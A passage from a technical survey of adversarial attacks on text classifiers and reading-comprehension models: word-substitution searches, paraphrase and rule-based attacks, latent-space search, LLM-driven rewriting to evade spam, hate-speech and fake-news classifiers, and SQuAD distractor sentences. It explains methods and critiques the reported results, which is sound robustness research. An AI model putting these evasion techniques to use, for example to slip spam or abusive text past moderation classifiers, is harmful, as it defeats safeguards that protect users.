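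TextFooler ranks the words before it knows whether they have useful synonyms. A word can be very important to the classifier and still have no replacement that does any harm. PWWS takes this into account by combining two quantities. Let P be the confidence in the correct label y. The saliency Sᵢ of word wᵢ is DeepWordBug's replace-1 score, the fall in P when "unknown" takes the word's place. PWWS also tries every candidate for wᵢ in the original text x and records the largest fall,

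ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with the best candidate for wᵢ).

It then ranks the words by

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ · e^(Sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(Sₖ),

and makes the chosen replacements in that order until the label changes. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.

Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they are small, and the softmax gives them fairly similar weights. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.40 and its best synonym lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, while another word has a saliency of 0.05 and its best synonym lowers confidence by 0.15. Without the softmax denominator, which is the same for both, the first word scores 0.10 × e^0.40 = 0.149 and the second scores 0.15 × e^0.05 = 0.158. PWWS therefore replaces the second word before the first, even though the first is eight times as salient.

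This ordering greatly reduces the number of replacements. Against a CNN on IMDB film reviews, ranking by saliency alone replaced 14.38% of the words and lowered accuracy to 9.64%, while PWWS replaced 3.81% and lowered it to 5.50%. PWWS would still fail on the clever and charming film, because it chooses each word's replacement based on the original text. It would pick "smart" and "delightful" and stop at 0.58.

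Greedy search often succeeds because the small effects of several swaps can add up. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) gives an example from a negative review of a dinosaur film. Replacing "boredom" with "ennui" lowered an LSTM's confidence in the "negative" label from 84% to 77%. Then replacing "save" with "preserve" lowered it to 63%, and finally replacing "unfortunately" with "regrettably" lowered it to 43%. The attack is white-box and uses the model's internal vectors to choose the WordNet synonym that moves the text furthest towards the boundary between two labels. It fooled the LSTM on 99.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with 84.1% for PWWS.

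### Searching with a population

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once. All of them come from the same mutation step:

1. Choose a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and leaving out common articles and prepositions.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours and drop any that lie too far away.
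3. Rank the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words, according to a language model trained on a billion words of text, and keep the best four.
4. Insert the one that most raises the victim's confidence in the wrong label the attacker wants.

The attack also uses the victim's confidence in that wrong label as each version's fitness. If the fittest version has changed the victim's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and crossover fills the other 59 places. For each child, the attack draws two parents at random, favoring fitter versions, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random. It then mutates the child. The search stops after 20 generations.

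This method can solve the example where greedy search fails. Some of the first mutations change "clever" to "smart", which gives 0.70, and others change "charming" to "delightful", which gives 0.84. The texts with "delightful" are less fit, but some may survive. If a later mutation replaces "clever" in one of them, "smart" would give 0.58 and "ingenious" 0.41, so the method selects "ingenious".

Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic attack with a greedy version that used the same mutation step. On IMDB reviews, the genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words, while the greedy version succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%.

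Searches that keep a population of texts need many queries to the model. Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler local search that keeps only one text. At each step it can replace another word, restore an original word, or exchange one replacement for a different one, and it makes whichever change helps the attack most. In the example it would choose "smart", then "delightful", then exchange "smart" for "ingenious". They used this search in place of the original one in several attacks and kept the candidate words the same. The short film reviews in the table come from the MR collection. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs that a model classifies by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

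| Candidate words | Victim and data | Original search: success, queries | Local search: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | LSTM, IMDB | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
| Sememe attack | BERT, SNLI | 76.4%, 2,151 | 76.4%, 233 |
| PWWS | CNN, IMDB | 82.8%, 153 | 85.6%, 599 |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |

The sememe attack searches with a particle swarm, another population method, in which each text moves towards the best versions found so far. Local search needed far fewer queries than either population method, but four to five times as many as the greedy searches. It found successful combinations that the greedy searches had missed, so a failed greedy attack is weak evidence that a text is safe. Other researchers have tried to prove, for a given text, that no allowed combination changes the label.

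### What the attacks achieved

The next table gives the main results that the attacks' developers reported. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only texts that the victim model had classified correctly and reported a success rate, so the accuracies after their attack are estimates from that rate. Neither they nor Ren and colleagues counted queries. The query counts marked "rerun" come from Liu and colleagues, who used texts of 10 to 100 words.

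| Attack | Victim and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | 90% | about 3% | 14.7% | 2,257 (rerun) |
| Genetic | simple network, SNLI | 83% | about 25% | 23% | 2,989 (rerun) |
| PWWS | CNN, IMDB | 86.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 153 (rerun) |
| PWWS | LSTM, IMDB | 84.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 153 (rerun) |
| PWWS | CNN, AG's News | 90.6% | 56.7% | 16.8% | 75 (rerun) |
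| PWWS | LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 92.0% | 53.0% | 35.1% | not given |
| TextFooler | LSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Long texts are easier to attack because they contain more words to choose from. Attacks on IMDB reviews needed to change only a few per cent of the words. The second sentences in SNLI average eight or nine words, so changing two alters more than a fifth of the sentence. The genetic attack also had a harder task on SNLI than TextFooler did, because it had to turn "follows" into "contradicts" or the reverse, while any wrong answer counted as a success for TextFooler.

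BERT resisted TextFooler somewhat better than the older models, but it still lost most of its accuracy. The attack was least effective on real and fake news articles, where the three attacked models kept accuracies between 15.9% and 19.3%. It was easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to do the reverse.

The reported success rate of PWWS on AG's News varies widely between studies. Ren and colleagues' results imply that the attack fooled their CNN on about 37% of the stories the model had classified correctly. Meng and Wattenhofer measured 86% against their own CNN, and Liu and colleagues measured 81%. The three studies used different copies of the models and different selections of stories, and none explains the difference. The gap is larger than most of the gaps these papers report between rival attacks. TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack on IMDB, 99.7% against 97.0%,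 is also doubtful because, as Morris and colleagues found, TextFooler had looser rules about what counts as a synonym.

TextFooler's texts transferred moderately well. Those that fooled one model also fooled another 10% to 25% of the time on IMDB and 32% to 51% of the time on SNLI. Training on altered texts did little to protect models from further attacks. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered texts to their training data, and the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly but was no harder to attack on new reviews. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, which raised its accuracy under attack on short film reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

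### The developers' own human studies

Each group asked people whether the altered texts still deserved their original labels.

| Attack | Who judged | Result for labels | Result for similarity or naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 20 volunteers | 92.3% of answers matched the original label | 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different) |
| PWWS | six crowd workers | accuracy fell from 98% to 93% and from 93% to 88% on film reviews, and from 63.9% to 58.0% on news | suspicion of machine editing rose, for example from 1.80 to 2.50 out of 5 |
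| TextFooler | two native speakers per task | same label as the original for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs | similarity of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 |

All three groups took these results as evidence that the attacks preserve the correct answer. They do for most texts, but 8% to 15% of labels changed under TextFooler, and PWWS lowered human readers' accuracy by five or six percentage points each time. The attacks' success rates treat the original answer as correct for every altered text. Part of the measured success therefore comes from texts whose correct answer had changed, although people also disagree about the labels of some unaltered texts.

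The evidence on similarity is weaker. The altered reviews averaged 2.23 on Alzantot and colleagues' scale, only slightly on the similar side of the 2.5 midpoint. Their volunteers also didn't label any unaltered reviews for comparison. For the sememe attack, Liu and colleagues asked three film fans to label 100 altered sentences. The fans gave the original label to 79% of these sentences, compared with 87% of the unaltered ones.

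Sentence pairs are particularly risky because a small change of meaning can change the correct answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence is about a kid in a red hat and the second says that a kid is running. If the attack changes the second "kid" to "girl", the second sentence no longer follows from the first, because the kid may be a boy, so a model that changes its answer is correct. They also list words used in the wrong sense, such as "testify the ransom money" where the man is showing the money, and grammatical errors such as "a man with headphones is motorcycle". Later independent re-tests of TextFooler and the genetic attack gave less favourable results than these studies.

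### Searching with only the label

Every search described so far uses the model's confidence values to tell whether a swap has helped. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) avoided the need for these values by starting with a text that already fools the model and working back towards the original. Lowd and Meek had used the same idea against spam filters 15 years earlier.

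1. The attack replaces randomly chosen words with random candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings until the label changes. It gives up if it has replaced 30% of the words without success.
2. It tests which original words it can restore without losing the wrong label. It restores them in order, beginning with the one whose return makes the text most similar to the original, and stops before the label would change back.
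3. A genetic algorithm improves what is left. Fitness is now the similarity to the original text, and any version that the model classifies correctly drops out. A mutation first tries to restore the original word. If that fails, it looks for a synonym that brings the text closer to the original while the label stays wrong.

The random first step damages the text badly, and the other two steps undo most of the damage. On IMDB reviews, an average of 20.1% of the words differed from the original after the first step, 6.0% after the second and 3.1% after the third.

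Maheshwary and colleagues compared their results against BERT with the figures that Jin and colleagues had published for TextFooler.

| Data | TextFooler: accuracy after, words changed | Label-only attack: accuracy after, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5%, 16.7% | 7.4%, 10.7% |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 6.1% | 1.1%, 3.1% |
| AG's News | 12.5%, 22.0% | 5.8%, 12.2% |
| SNLI | 4.0%, 18.5% | 5.2%, 16.7% |

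The label-only attack did better than TextFooler on three of the four datasets despite having less information, probably because it searches much more. TextFooler goes through the words once and never reconsiders a choice, while the label-only attack keeps revising its replacements for up to 100 rounds. A single mutation can take as many as 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report the total number of queries, which matters to an attacker who pays for each one or risks being noticed. They also excluded texts with more than 25% of their words changed, which lowers their average percentage of changed words, while TextFooler had no such limit.

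Human judges gave the original labels to 96% of a sample of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the altered SNLI pairs. Even so, some of the published examples are poor. In one, "not necessarily for kids" became "not definitely for kids". In another, the first sentence places larger ski resorts 90 minutes away, and in the second, we could reach them with a 90-minute journey. The attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, and BERT's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral". This was counted as a success, but "neutral" is the right answer for the altered pair, since the first sentence doesn't mention skating.

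### A genetic attack from 2026

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published GAversary, which combines a genetic algorithm with a search for words that suit the context. To replace a word, the attack hides it and uses up to four words on either side to estimate an embedding that fits the gap. The nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings become the candidates, and the attack picks the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label. Unlike TextFooler, it doesn't check part of speech or sentence similarity.

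The published examples cast some doubt on how much the context helps. In a review of a film that "uses some of the figures from the real-life story", GAversary changed "figures" to "numerals". "Numerals" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "figures", an error that looking at the neighbouring words should prevent. GAversary also repeatedly changed "the" to "per", although it was supposed to leave such words alone.

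| Victim and data | Accuracy before | After BAE | After A2T | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| LSTM, MR | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| BERT, AG's News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary did more damage than its two rivals in every test, but on the film reviews it changed 20% to 21% of the words, compared with 11% to 14% for the others. It also needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many queries as BAE. Singh and colleagues did not ask people whether the altered texts kept their labels, so some of the extra damage may come from texts whose meaning had changed. The paper also reports its search settings inconsistently, giving a population of 60 and a limit of 20 generations in the text but a population of 20 and a limit of 30 in the list of settings.

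The comparison leaves out TextFooler, whose paper reported lower accuracies seven years earlier. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on the same collection of film reviews while changing 16.7% of the words, and to 12.5% on AG's News. The two papers used different copies of BERT, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the newer attack is stronger.

Singh and colleagues attacked ready-made CNN, LSTM and BERT models from the TextAttack toolkit, the same three types that Jin and colleagues attacked in 2019. Singh and colleagues mention larger language models, such as LLaMA and Mixtral, only as a possible source of better replacement words.

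## Rewriting the whole sentence

Replacing single words barely changes a sentence's structure, but people often say the same thing with a quite different structure. A good paraphrase is the closest equivalent in language to the faint pixel changes that fool image classifiers, because it keeps the meaning however much the wording changes.

Good paraphrases are hard to generate automatically. No list of synonyms covers whole sentences, and a rewrite can lose a clause. Researchers also had no large public collection of paraphrased sentences for training a model.

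### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) took their training data from a collection of more than 50 million pairs of English sentences made by back-translation. Each pair started as an English sentence with a Czech translation, and a translation model then turned the Czech back into English to give a second version of the sentence.

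Back-translation often keeps the structure of the original sentence. To get other structures, Iyyer and colleagues ran every pair of sentences through a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases. They then trained a network to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the parse of the second.

Writing out a full parse for every paraphrase would be laborious, so an attacker supplies a template with only the top two levels of the parse. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Another network expands the template into a full parse, which the paraphrase network follows. The table shows the paraphrases of "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" produced with four templates.

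| Template | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, noun phrase, verb phrase | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief |
| Quotation, noun phrase, verb phrase | "you seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes." you said |
| Question starting with a modal verb | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |
| An unusual pattern that doesn't suit the sentence | look at the time the thief comes |

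Iyyer and colleagues present only the last as a failure, but the third also changes the meaning, because the speaker is now looking for a burglar.

Crowd workers rated 100 paraphrases that had passed an automatic similarity filter. They judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. Ordinary back-translation scored about the same (65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%), so controlling the structure of the paraphrases barely reduced their quality. However, the output matched the requested template only 51.6% of the time.

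The attack paraphrases each example using ten templates, drawn at random from a list of 20 common ones. An example counts as broken if the victim model classified the original correctly and got at least one paraphrase wrong. The victims were LSTMs that classified sentences from film reviews or judged how two short sentences relate. For comparison, Iyyer and colleagues tried the ten most probable back-translations of each sentence.

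| Data and attack | Examples broken | Altered texts that kept their label, according to people | Examples broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, templates | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews, back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Sentence pairs, templates | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Sentence pairs, back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Some of the successes are convincing. The LSTM classified "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" correctly but misclassified "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Others are unconvincing, such as a paraphrase of a favourable review that dropped the words "moody" and "heartbreaking" and began "so he's filmed". Nearly a quarter of the template attack's successes did not keep their label, though some of that may be ordinary disagreement about labels, which can't be ruled out because the workers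 didn't label the original sentences.

Iyyer and colleagues retrained the models on the original training sentences plus paraphrases of them, which left accuracy on ordinary text almost unchanged. They tested the retrained models with the same set of templates, so the improvement may not extend to other sentence structures.

### Turning one failure into a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wanted to help developers find bugs. They call a paraphrase that changes a model's answer a semantically equivalent adversary. To find one, they translate a sentence x into French and Portuguese and back again, and show the results to the model until its answer changes. The translation models also give the probability P(x′ | x) of getting the paraphrase x′ from x. The similarity score is

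S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)),

where P(x | x) is the probability of getting the original sentence back.

Suppose a paraphrase has a probability of 0.05. If the sentence has many equally good paraphrases, the original may also get 0.05, and the paraphrase scores 1. If the original gets 0.50, the paraphrase scores 0.10. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgments to set the cut-off at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original and still count as equivalent.

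Developers don't have time to read thousands of individual failures, so the method turns them into search-and-replace rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the model, the candidate rules include "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color" and "What" + noun → "Which" + noun. The broadest rule, "What" → "Which", would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The method therefore keeps only rules that preserve the meaning in at least 90% of cases, as measured by the similarity score.

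It then chooses a small set of rules that together cause as many errors as possible. Different rules can cause some of the same errors, so this objective is submodular, and greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Finally, a person reviews the rules and rejects those that change the meaning.

The rule "What is" → "What's" shows how one failure generalizes. The victim here is BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage.

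| Question after the rule | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| What's been the result of this publicity? | increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct | teacher misconduct |
| What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions | Teachers in Wales |
| What's a Hauptlied? | main hymn | Veni redemptor gentium |
| What's the oncorhynchus also called? | chum salmon | keta |

The last answer is not clearly wrong, since the scientific name of the chum salmon is *Oncorhynchus keta*. The first question originally began "What has", so it needs a more general rule, which replaces "What" and any third-person singular verb with "What's". That rule flipped 2% of the model's correct answers. A version that contracts only "is" but also applies after "who" flipped 1%, or 70 answers.

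Ribeiro and colleagues found similar rules for a model that answers questions about pictures and for one that classifies film reviews.

| Model | Rule | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | "?" → "??" | 3% |
| Questions about a passage | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 1% |
| Questions about pictures | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about pictures | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
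| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |
| Film reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% |

Some of these failures have obvious causes. The picture model's training data contained no questions beginning with "Which" and probably used American spelling.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write rules of their own. The experts' rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of correct film-review labels. The automatic rules that the same experts accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and the experts spent less time reviewing rules than writing them.

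However, the experts rejected many of the automatic rules. Of 20 rules per task, they accepted an average of 17.3 for film reviews but only 8.7 for pictures. One rejected rule turned "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?".

Having people choose among the candidates also improved the search for individual paraphrases. The paraphrase with the highest similarity score both fooled the model and kept the original meaning in 36% of comparisons for pictures and 26% for reviews. Crowd workers who had ten attempts at writing their own did about as well, at 34% and 25%. When workers chose from the five highest-scoring paraphrases, the figures rose to 45% and 33%.

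After the models were retrained on text altered by the accepted rules, those rules flipped 1.4% of answers for pictures and 3.4% for reviews, down from 12.6% for both. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. As with the templates, the models were tested on the same rules used to retrain them.

### The nearest sentence in a hidden space

An attacker could change a sentence in a series of small steps, as with an image, if each sentence had a position in a continuous space. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, built such a space with a generative adversarial network. This consists of a generator, trained to turn random numbers into realistic data, and a critic, trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. In their text model, 100 numbers determine a sentence. They also trained an inverter to map a sentence back to its 100 numbers.

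Let I be the inverter, G the generator and f the victim model. Given an input sentence x, the attack looks for the point z* closest to I(x) for which f(G(z*)) differs from f(x), and returns the sentence G(z*).

1. It converts the original sentence x into the point I(x).
2. It picks 100 random points within a distance of 0.01, generates a sentence from each and runs the victim on it.
3. If no answer changes, it tries points between 0.01 and 0.02 away, then between 0.02 and 0.03, and so on.
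4. Once at least one sentence changes the answer, it returns the one whose point is closest to I(x).

"Nearest" therefore means the shortest straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, among the points the search tried. Training rewards the network for reproducing sentences and making new ones look real, but it doesn't require sentences at neighbouring points to mean the same thing.

Small moves often change a sentence's meaning. Moves from "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" gave sentences in which the man plays an acoustic guitar, plays an accordion and, finally, plays "with an elephant". All of these are fluent and share a pattern with the original, but they describe different events.

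This matters most when the correct answer depends on details. In one example, a man walks among large trees in the first sentence and is lost in the woods in the second, which may or may not be true given the first. The attack changed the second sentence to "The man is lost in a bed", and the victim model's answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction". Most people would agree with the new answer, so the model has made no mistake.

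Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance as a measure of robustness that needs no labelled data. They attacked three models with accuracies of 62.0%, 69.6% and 89.0%, and the average distances needed to change their answers were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26. But a larger distance makes it more likely that the correct answer has changed. In a small pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question, people judged 81% of the altered sentences similar to the original for attacks on the middle model, and 58% for attacks on the most accurate one. The participants were not asked whether the original label still held. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small moves keep a sentence in the same class.

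The drift in meaning does less harm when the model's output can be checked against the new sentence alone. Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences with two verbs where Google Translate dropped one of the verbs in German. One result was "A man is laughing walking down the ground", which it translated as German for a man laughing on the floor. The English is poor, but the missing verb is an error regardless of what the sentence was before it was rewritten.

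### Control, fluency and meaning

| | Templates | Back-translation and rules | Hidden-space search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The attacker chooses a structure, and the output matches it about half the time | Each rule specifies the exact edit | The attacker controls only the distance |
| Fluency | 62% grammatical paraphrases | Not rated separately | 78% to 86% grammatical |
| Closeness of meaning | 18% not paraphrases | Experts accepted 43% of the rules for pictures and 87% for reviews | 58% to 81% similar |

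The studies measured different things, so these percentages can't rank the methods precisely. Rules that people have checked preserve meaning most reliably, partly because they change so little. The paraphrases that Ribeiro and colleagues generated differed from the originals by an average of six to nine characters, compared with 18 to 43 for those that people wrote. Many of the generated paraphrases swap a single word, such as "males" for "men". Templates can rearrange a whole sentence but garble more of the results, and the hidden-space search produces fluent sentences that may be about something else.

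Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) judged that whole-sentence attacks usually produce poor text, so in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* they rewrote one phrase at a time. Their attack hides a phrase that is important to the victim model's prediction and has a language model propose up to 5,000 replacements. A second language model, trained further on labelled texts, estimates how probable each replacement is in texts of each class. To keep the correct label, the attack discards any replacement that is more probable under another label than under the original.

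Suppose a favourable restaurant review says that the soup was "really delicious". If "quite tasty" has a probability of 0.0004 in positive reviews and 0.0001 in negative ones, the filter accepts it as a replacement. It would reject "barely edible" if those probabilities were reversed. A general similarity score might accept both phrases because both describe soup. Lei and colleagues found in a human evaluation that this attack preserved labels better than competing attacks.

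### Language models that write the attacks

Large language models can now rewrite a text fluently on request, without templates or translation. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as both attackers and victims. The victims classified texts as spam, hate speech, toxic comments or fake news, and the attacker received only their labels. Both models were released in 2024, and newer models have since overtaken them.

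The main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives the same language model four jobs through different prompts:

1. Explain why the victim would have labelled the text as, for example, spam.
2. Turn the explanation into instructions for rewriting the text.
3. Rewrite it.
4. Rate the similarity of the old and new texts from 1 to 10.

If the victim's label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the attack revises the instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor, a version that skips the explanation and the tailored instructions, costs about 1.5 cents per text on GPT-4o, compared with about 7 cents for the full attack.

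| Task | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic | Llama-3-70B: Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam, second collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier attack, PromptAttack, has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without information about which changes affect the victim model. It succeeded on fewer than 1.2% of the texts in every test, so the victim models are hard to fool with unguided rewording. Dynamic Deceptor's texts were also fluent. A filter for improbable wording, set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, missed at least 91% of them.

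Whether the altered texts kept their labels is much less certain. Sultana and colleagues report no human ratings of the texts and rely on a language model's similarity scores. They had good reason not to use the Universal Sentence Encoder, as many word-swapping attacks do. It gave a similarity of 0.82 to a pair of sentences in which one calls a project a complete success and the other calls it a complete failure, while GPT-4o gave the pair 1 out of 10. But language models also make mistakes. Many of Static Deceptor's spam texts for Llama contained only fragments of the original message, and Llama still rated them as highly similar to it.

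Sultana and colleagues inspected some texts themselves and found that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, as the attack was designed to make them. In one published example, the instructions were to remove all aggressive, profane and derogatory language from a comment so that it would no longer seem toxic. In another, the attack replaced an insult for a woman with "this person". A classifier that no longer labels such a text hateful may well be right, so the success rates of up to 98.9% on hate speech are weak evidence of how easily real hate speech gets past these models.

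The fake-news rewrites have a similar problem. One changed the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to the claim that he "supported" it, which is a different statement and needs its own fact-check. The spam results are more plausible, because a message can change its wording completely and still serve the spammer. One rewrite replaced an urgent request to call a number with a polite note about billing changes that asked the reader to call the same number. Other rewrites lost their links or phone numbers. A spammer would have to put these back before sending the message, and the classifier might then flag it again.

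## Misleading sentences added to reading-comprehension passages

In 2017, Jia and Liang kept the passage, question and answer, and added one sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. They targeted overstability, a model's failure to notice differences in meaning, and so avoided a problem with attacks that rewrite a text, which often change its correct answer.

They used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowd workers wrote its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph, such as "gravity" for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?"

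The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words and ignores punctuation and articles. Suppose the correct answer is "monsoon trough" and a model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the model's answer has four words, two of which are correct, so precision is 0.5. It contains both words of the correct answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually multiply it by 100.

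By 2017, the best system scored 84.7 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for people. But every SQuAD question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can do well by finding the sentence most like the question and picking a name or date of the right type from it. Even a simple linear model built by Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time.

### How AddSent writes a sentence

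The attack appends a sentence to the passage and leaves the question and correct answer unchanged. The altered example is valid as long as the added sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, generates this sentence in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. It changes the meaning of the question. WordNet antonyms replace nouns and adjectives, and the nearest word in the GloVe embeddings with the same part of speech replaces each name or number. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the attack gives up.
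2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. Here it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence independently, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. The attack then runs the model with each surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

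Embeddings place related words close together even when their meanings differ. This was a problem for attackers looking for synonyms, but it helps AddSent. Replacing "ABC" with "NBC", for example, makes the added sentence irrelevant to the question but keeps it similar enough to mislead a model.

One of the resulting passages is about the quarterbacks Peyton Manning and John Elway. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a model correctly answered "John Elway". After the attack added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

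### Three variants

AddOneSent skips AddSent's final comparison and adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny searches for ten words that mislead the model, whether or not they form a grammatical sentence. It starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common ones and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the expected F1, the average F1 of the possible answers weighted by the model's probability for each. It stops when the model's top answer shares no word with the correct one. After three unsuccessful rounds, it adds four more random starting sequences and searches all five for another three rounds.

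For example, suppose a model is asked which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880. It gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.7, and the other 0.3 goes to answers that share no words with it. A new word in the added text then lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.6. The top answer is still "Prague", with an F1 of 1, but the search keeps the new word because the expected F1 has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6.

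For a ten-word question, testing 30 candidates at each of ten positions takes 300 queries per sequence in each round. Three rounds with one sequence and three with five take up to 5,400 queries.

AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words, to test whether text that has nothing obvious in common with the question can mislead a model.

| Attack | What it adds | Access to the model |
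|---|---|---|
| AddSent | A grammatical sentence resembling the question | At most five queries, answers only |
| AddOneSent | A grammatical sentence resembling the question | None |
| AddAny | Ten words, including words from the question | Thousands of queries, with probabilities |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Thousands of queries, with probabilities |

### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They developed the attacks on four systems, the single-model and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM (an ensemble combines the predictions of several models). They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve systems they had not used during development.

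| Text added | Average F1, all sixteen models | Average F1, first four models | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | not tested | 6.7 | not tested |
| AddCommon | not tested | 46.1 | not tested |

No model withstood the attack, and a high score on ordinary questions did not reliably predict robustness. The ReasoNet ensemble scored 81.1 on ordinary questions and DCR scored 69.3, but under AddSent their scores were almost the same, at 39.4 and 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, with just over 46. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer linking distant parts of the paragraph helped these models gather evidence for the correct answer, but they didn't test this.

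Most of people's apparent 13.1-point loss under AddSent comes from how the attack chooses its sentence. It shows each version of the passage to a different group of three people and counts the worst answer. Even if five groups all saw the original passage, and each had an independent 92.6% chance of answering correctly, all five would be right only 0.926⁵, or 68%, of the time. A trained model normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same text, so repeated testing alone would not lower its score.

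People see only a single version under AddOneSent, so it is the fairer comparison. People lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8. When people answered a question correctly at first but incorrectly under AddSent, they chose words from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

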